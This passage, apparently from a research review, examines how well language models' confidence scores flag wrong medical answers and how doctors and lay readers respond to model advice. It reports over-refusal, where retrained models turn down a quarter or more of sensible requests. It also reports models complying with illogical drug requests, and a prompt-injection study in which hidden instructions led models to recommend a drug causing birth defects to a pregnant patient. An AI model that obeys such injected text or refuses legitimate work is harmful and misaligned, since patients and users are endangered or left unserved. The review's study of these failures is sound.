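GPT-5 appears to do worst at declining to answer but best at lowering its confidence, which fell by 12 points. The wording of the new option may explain this difference. The questions still contained all their original information, and only the correct answer was missing from the list. A model that worked out the right diagnosis therefore had no true statement to choose. Picking the nearest option with low confidence was a sensible response, although the researchers count it as a hallucination.

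In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the options alone and added warnings. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might be insufficient and that it should answer cautiously. GPT-5's confidence went from 80.9% to 79.8% and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. They regard this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems wrong, or at least unproven, because the questions hadn't changed and the models' accuracy barely moved, so a well-calibrated score should have stayed where it was. The experiment does show that an operator can't fix overconfidence by adding a general warning to the prompt.

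Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured only whether models answered correctly. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of the questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of them lost most.

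Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models rely on familiar answer patterns more than on reasoning. Alternatively, the models may have learned from real examinations that "none of the above" is seldom right. Nobody recorded whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

Newer models do much better when the prompt mentions that the right option or necessary information may be missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed one or the other and told the model which option to choose in such cases. The test again measured only answers. GPT-5.5 answered 94 of 100 unaltered questions correctly and chose the designated option for 88 and 83 of 100 in the two altered versions. An operator who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore include such an option and tell the model about it. This is harder to do for a doctor's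 free-text question, which has no list of options.

### Missing and conflicting findings

Real cases are more often missing a finding than an answer option. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) measured a model's confidence on 45 invented descriptions of patients with memory problems. The model had to decide whether the cause was more likely an Alzheimer-type illness or depression. Some descriptions left out useful information, such as a relative's account or a cognitive test, and others included signs of both conditions.

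Missing information lowered GPT-4.1-nano's average confidence by 4.8 points, after allowing for the strength of the evidence and the wording of the prompt. Conflicting signs lowered it by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Results were worst for patients with moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease and some signs of depression, where the model was right in 4 of 9 replies with an average confidence of 73%. Those nine replies cover only three patients, each tested with three prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

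Nazzal wrote nine case descriptions in which the evidence favoured neither diagnosis. GPT-4.1-nano indicated that it needed more information in all 27 replies, yet its average confidence was between 64% and 71%, when about 50% would have been appropriate. As in the experiments with short stories about stamps and cases, asking directly about missing evidence revealed more doubt than the confidence scores reflected.

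GPT-5.5 made no errors where a correct diagnosis existed, and its average confidence was 79%. AUROC cannot be measured without errors, and their absence suggests that these descriptions are too easy to test current models.

### Invented tests, signs and diseases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) recorded models' replies but not their confidence. They wrote 300 case descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Doctors checked the descriptions. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

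Across six models and several ways of prompting, 50% to 82% of replies built on false information. A prompt written to caution against this cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words instead of sampling at random, brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the errors don't come from random sampling, so checking whether repeated samples agree would probably miss many of them, though Omar and colleagues did not test this. In the press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Mount Sinai warns that one misleading phrase can produce a "confident yet entirely wrong answer", but "confident" describes the tone of the reply, not a measured score.

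The consequences of an elaboration also vary. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, 45 of them about something that doesn't exist. They sorted the errors by what a clinician acting on them would do, because a plain hallucination rate counts a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol equally. Using a single confidence threshold for every kind of medical answer has the same problem.

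### Illogical requests and hidden instructions

A model may carry out a request that makes no sense even when it has the information to recognise this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, measured only whether models complied with such requests. They asked for texts that treated the generic and brand names of 50 drugs as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, and Llama-3-8B complied in 47 of 50 cases.

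The failure was easy to reduce. When the prompt said that the model could refuse and reminded it to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Training GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests raised its refusals on a separate set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, and the improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places. However, the retrained GPT-4o-mini carried out only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and the retrained Llama-3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues call this a good balance, but that is a generous description of models that refuse a quarter or more of legitimate requests.

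These results suggest a problem that better calibration would not fix. If asked whether acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, GPT-4o could truthfully answer "yes" with high confidence. But the false claim appears in text the user requested, which may not contain an answer that can be given a confidence score. A check would have to extract the claim and ask the model about it separately.

Other people can also insert instructions into a patient's conversation. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated this and measured only the resulting advice. Three small commercial models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 manipulated conversations, compared with 4 of 108 untouched ones. The unsafe advice persisted at the follow-up question in 75 of the manipulated conversations. The researchers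 then tested three larger models five times each on one scenario, involving a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the larger models could also be manipulated.

Models also produce medical disinformation when users ask for it. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that every model tested, including DeepSeek-R1, was substantially vulnerable to such requests.

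A confidence score is a doubtful defence against someone who controls part of the prompt, because that person can ask for a high score along with the bad advice. Obadinma and Zhu found that plain requests changed older models' scores a lot. The hidden text would at least not directly affect a score from a separate model that sees only the patient's own words and the final recommendation.

### Unusual patients and unfamiliar records

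Medical inputs can differ from examination questions even when nobody has tampered with them. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes clinical notes as a mix of free text and structured fields, full of jargon, abbreviations and local documentation habits. A confidence threshold that works on tidy questions may fail on such notes, or on patients with rare conditions.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho give current figures for one such change. Besides MetaMedQA, they used 915 diagnostic cases from reports in ten leading journals, which tend to publish unusual cases. The creators of this set had removed cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong answer options on mistakes by reasoning models. In a third set, PubMedQA, the model uses a research abstract to answer a question with yes, no or maybe. The table shows what happens if an operator accepts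 every answer with at least 0.9 confidence.

| Question set | GPT-6 Sol: accepted | GPT-6 Sol: accepted answers that are right | Jev: accepted | Jev: accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions (MetaMedQA) | 93.2% | 85.9% | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| Research abstracts | 74.2% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Published cases | 71.1% | 91.1% | 17.3% | 75.9% |

An operator who set Jev's threshold on the examination questions would expect about 7 errors per 100 accepted answers but would get 24 on the published cases. Jev's confidence scores were lower on these harder cases, so far fewer answers were accepted. However, its AUROC also fell, from 0.845 to 0.645, even though it had been trained for calibration.

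GPT-6 Sol performed better. Its average confidence was 91% on the published cases, compared with 97% on the examination questions, and its AUROC was 0.768. Its figure for accepted examination answers is lower mainly because that set contains the unanswerable questions. It recognised only about a quarter of the abstracts with inconclusive evidence.

Scores on the published cases may still overstate both systems' ability, because the cases were online before either system's release and every question listed the right diagnosis among its options. An older model, o1, solved 62% of the cases in this set with options and 31% without. In another test, on 34 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol got 28 right (82%), and its stated confidence averaged 94%. It was therefore overconfident by about 12 points on these cases, but 34 cases are too few to judge calibration.

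A stricter test of how a new setting affects confidence scores would set the threshold on one hospital's records and count the errors above it at another. The test could also set the threshold on doctors' descriptions of illnesses and count the errors above it on patients' descriptions of the same illnesses. The clearest sign that familiarity matters is still Bentegeac's finding that token probabilities were much less useful for two small models on Chinese examination questions.

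### Whether a threshold would have caught the errors

For the invented details, the illogical drug requests and the hidden instructions, no one knows, because the researchers collected no scores. Two of the studies that did collect them allow a partial answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report how many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Converted into counts out of 500 questions, their figures are:

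| Model | Wrong, original questions | Of these, above 0.8 | Wrong, right option removed | Of these, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 17 | 404 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 108 | 90 | 309 | 214 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 147 | 124 | 316 | 212 |
| Mistral-7B | 251 | 249 | 381 | 380 |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped about 80% of GPT-5's mistakes on the original questions and 77% on the altered ones. But GPT-5 made so many more mistakes on the altered questions that the number getting through would have risen from 17 to 93. The threshold would probably also have held back many right answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%. For Mistral-7B, the threshold would have been useless on both sets.

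According to the published totals, GPT-6 Sol gave 180 wrong answers on MetaMedQA with a confidence of at least 0.9. It made only 89 mistakes on questions that had an answer (counting "None of the above" as one), so at least 91 of the 180 were on unanswerable questions. Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would therefore have let through at least 61% of its 148 mistakes on unanswerable questions. Jev gave only 48 wrong answers at that level, so the same threshold would have stopped at least two thirds of its 145 mistakes on those questions.

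A stricter threshold would also have worked for GPT-6 Sol. When the threshold accepted 52.8% of all answers, 94.2% of the accepted answers were right, leaving about 42 errors in total. But GPT-6 Sol gets almost 95% of the answerable questions right, so an operator who tuned the threshold on ordinary examination questions would see little reason to send nearly half of them to a doctor.

Researchers could easily repeat the studies that recorded only answers and add a confidence score to each answer. They should test each case both with and without the false detail or hidden instruction, then report the share of bad replies that score above the threshold and the share of good replies that score below it. The second figure is needed because a model that gave every reply a low score would do well on the first.

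## What people and systems do with the score

A low confidence score on a wrong answer helps only if a person or program treats that answer differently. Most chatbot users have only a reply's wording to help them decide whether to believe it.

### How readers judge an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with people's belief that those answers are right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities, using P(True) for trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC of the model's confidence and of people's estimates.

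| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than guessing, although the models' token probabilities contained information that would have helped them. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so participants saw more low-confidence answers than an ordinary user would.

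In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They believed the answer more when the opening was more confident. They also found long explanations more convincing than short ones, and short ones more convincing than a bare answer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers).

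Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't know a better one and have nobody to ask.

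How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that comes with it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the overall range is large. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedging phrases change their meaning from one subject to another, so a reader who responds this strongly to wording could be badly misled.

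### Lay people with medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges make people more careful. They gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and allowed them to use any source. Three groups also saw replies from an invented search assistant, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. The replies were wrong for four of the eight questions. One group saw no hedges. In the other two groups, half the replies began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

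| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the assistant still did best, partly because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies.

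The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether a reply was right. They still helped because the assistant was wrong half the time, which made any reason to doubt it useful. First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the reply was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the reply was wrong. These figures imply that random first-person hedges would benefit users only if the assistant were right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a highly accurate system needs hedges that fall mostly on its wrong answers, which requires a score with good discrimination.

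A first-person hedge did not undo the harm of a wrong reply. People who saw a wrong reply with such a hedge got 52.0% of those four questions right, compared with 64.7% for people without the assistant. The hedges also reduced people's stated willingness to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so developers who add them may lose users.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have more knowledge to check a model's advice against, but wrong advice still affects them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that varied whether the advice contained errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The group whose advice contained serious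 errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was seriously wrong in three of them. As a warning, half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

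This trial is the closest thing to a test of a confidence display with doctors, and the result is encouraging. But the rating was an average from three models of different families, not ChatGPT's stated confidence in its own advice. ChatGPT might well have rated its own errors highly. The physicians also received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show how much the case-by-case rating contributed.

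Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were categories rather than fluent text, and the review calls it plausible that a language model's assured tone makes the problem worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

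The form of the advice also matters for doctors, though not in quite the same way as for lay readers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats with radiologists. Compared with no advice, ordinary model output raised their accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which covers the same experiment with 101 US radiologists, reports that step-by-step reasoning helped most and that the list made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The result for the list is surprising because listing alternatives might seem a natural way to express doubt. One possible explanation is that radiologists can check step-by-step reasoning against the image, while a list gives them little to check.

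The doctors who benefit most from a model's help with unusual patients may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and much of that benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

None of these experiments showed doctors a model's own confidence score and varied how well it matched the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether a better calibrated score would improve diagnoses. Reports from clinical tools in daily use are not covered here.

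### Whether models act on their own scores

A model that can decline to answer could in principle apply a confidence threshold itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, do this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*λ* for a wrong answer, with *λ* as high as 100. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule for such penalties, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.91 when *λ* is 10 and 0.99 when *λ* is 100.

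The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. The table shows five of the models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns give points divided by 1 + *λ*, first when the model decided whether to answer and then when software declined for it whenever its stated confidence was too low.

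| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Points, own decisions | Points, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

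At 51% confidence and a penalty of 10, answering loses 4.4 points on average by the model's own estimate, yet GPT-5-nano usually answered. Enforcing the rule removed nearly all of its losses. Even with the rule enforced, all ten models scored below the 0 they would have earned by declining every question, because too many wrong answers had very high confidence. Wang and colleagues are therefore too generous on this test when they take such gains as a sign that the confidence scores are useful even though the models don't use them. The evidence for their view is stronger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the rule improved every model's result and left nine of the ten above zero on average over all penalties.

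The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer. But also telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond somewhat to such incentives, so the complete rigidity that Wang and colleagues found may not apply to every model.

Kumaran found a closer link between stated confidence and the decision to answer. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, the decision accounted for about 35% of the variation in one form of stated confidence, beyond what correctness explained, while correctness accounted for 0.2%. The two findings are compatible, because a model can state lower confidence on the questions it declines and still not decline more questions when errors are penalized more heavily. The models Kumaran tested were also more likely to decline questions they had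 earlier got wrong, in every combination of model, question set and prompt.

An operator who wants a particular error rate should therefore apply the confidence threshold in software outside the model. The model's own refusals are worth keeping as an extra warning, but they can't replace that threshold.

### Setting a threshold for referral

The right threshold depends on what an error costs compared with a check. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer costs *W*, having a person check an answer costs *R*, and the person corrects every error. Releasing an answer that has probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, so release is cheaper than checking when

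$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{W}$$

If one error is as bad as ten checks, the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 0.90. It rises to 0.99 if an error is as bad as a hundred checks. These thresholds are right only if the score equals the answer's true chance of being correct.

In an invented example, software answers questions about whether a new drug is safe with a patient's other medicines. A general practice grades 1,000 of its answers and finds the software's confidence score perfectly calibrated. A hospital clinic for kidney patients, many of whom take ten or more drugs, then adopts the same software.

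| Score | Practice: answers | Practice: right | Kidney clinic: answers | Kidney clinic: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 400 | 320 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 300 | 210 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 300 | 150 |

The next table compares the thresholds, assuming that each wrong answer released costs as much as ten checks by a pharmacist. The total cost is the number of checks plus ten for each wrong answer released.

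| Answers released | Practice: wrong released | Practice: right withheld | Practice: cost | Kidney clinic: wrong released | Kidney clinic: right withheld | Kidney clinic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 850 | 1,000 | 0 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Score above 0.9 | 25 | 375 | 750 | 80 | 360 | 1,400 |
| Score above 0.8 | 70 | 120 | 900 | 170 | 150 | 2,000 |
| All | 150 | 0 | 1,500 | 320 | 0 | 3,200 |

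For the practice, 0.9 is the best threshold. Lowering it to 0.8 would save 300 checks, 255 of them on right answers, but release 45 more errors. Boie and colleagues describe the same trade-off for medical models and conclude that no threshold suits every use. (They write that lowering the threshold withholds more right answers, but raising it is what does so.)

At the kidney clinic, the same threshold releases 80 wrong answers out of 400, an error rate of 20% instead of 5%. The total cost is 1,400, which is more than if a pharmacist checked every answer. No other threshold would help, because even the answers with the highest score are right only 80% of the time. Relabelling 0.95 as 0.80 would make the score match the actual accuracy, and the rule would then correctly send every answer to the pharmacist. To release any answers safely, the clinic would need a score that identifies a more reliable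 group of answers for its own patients.

The staff might not notice the problem, because the share of answers going to the pharmacist rises only from 50% to 60%, and the pharmacist never sees the released answers, which contain the dangerous errors. Checking a random sample of released answers would quickly reveal the problem. In a sample of 100, the clinic would find about 20 errors, compared with the roughly 5 it would expect if the practice's results carried over. An increase of this size is realistic, since Jev's error rate above the same threshold more than tripled between examination questions and published cases.

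The example also assumes that the pharmacist corrects every wrong answer, which is doubtful given the studies of doctors and lay people. The 500 answers that go to the pharmacist include 125 wrong ones. If the pharmacist sees the software's answer first and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, another 50 errors get through, and the total rises from 25 to 75. Asking the pharmacist to reach a view before seeing the software's answer might prevent some of these errors, but checks would take longer.
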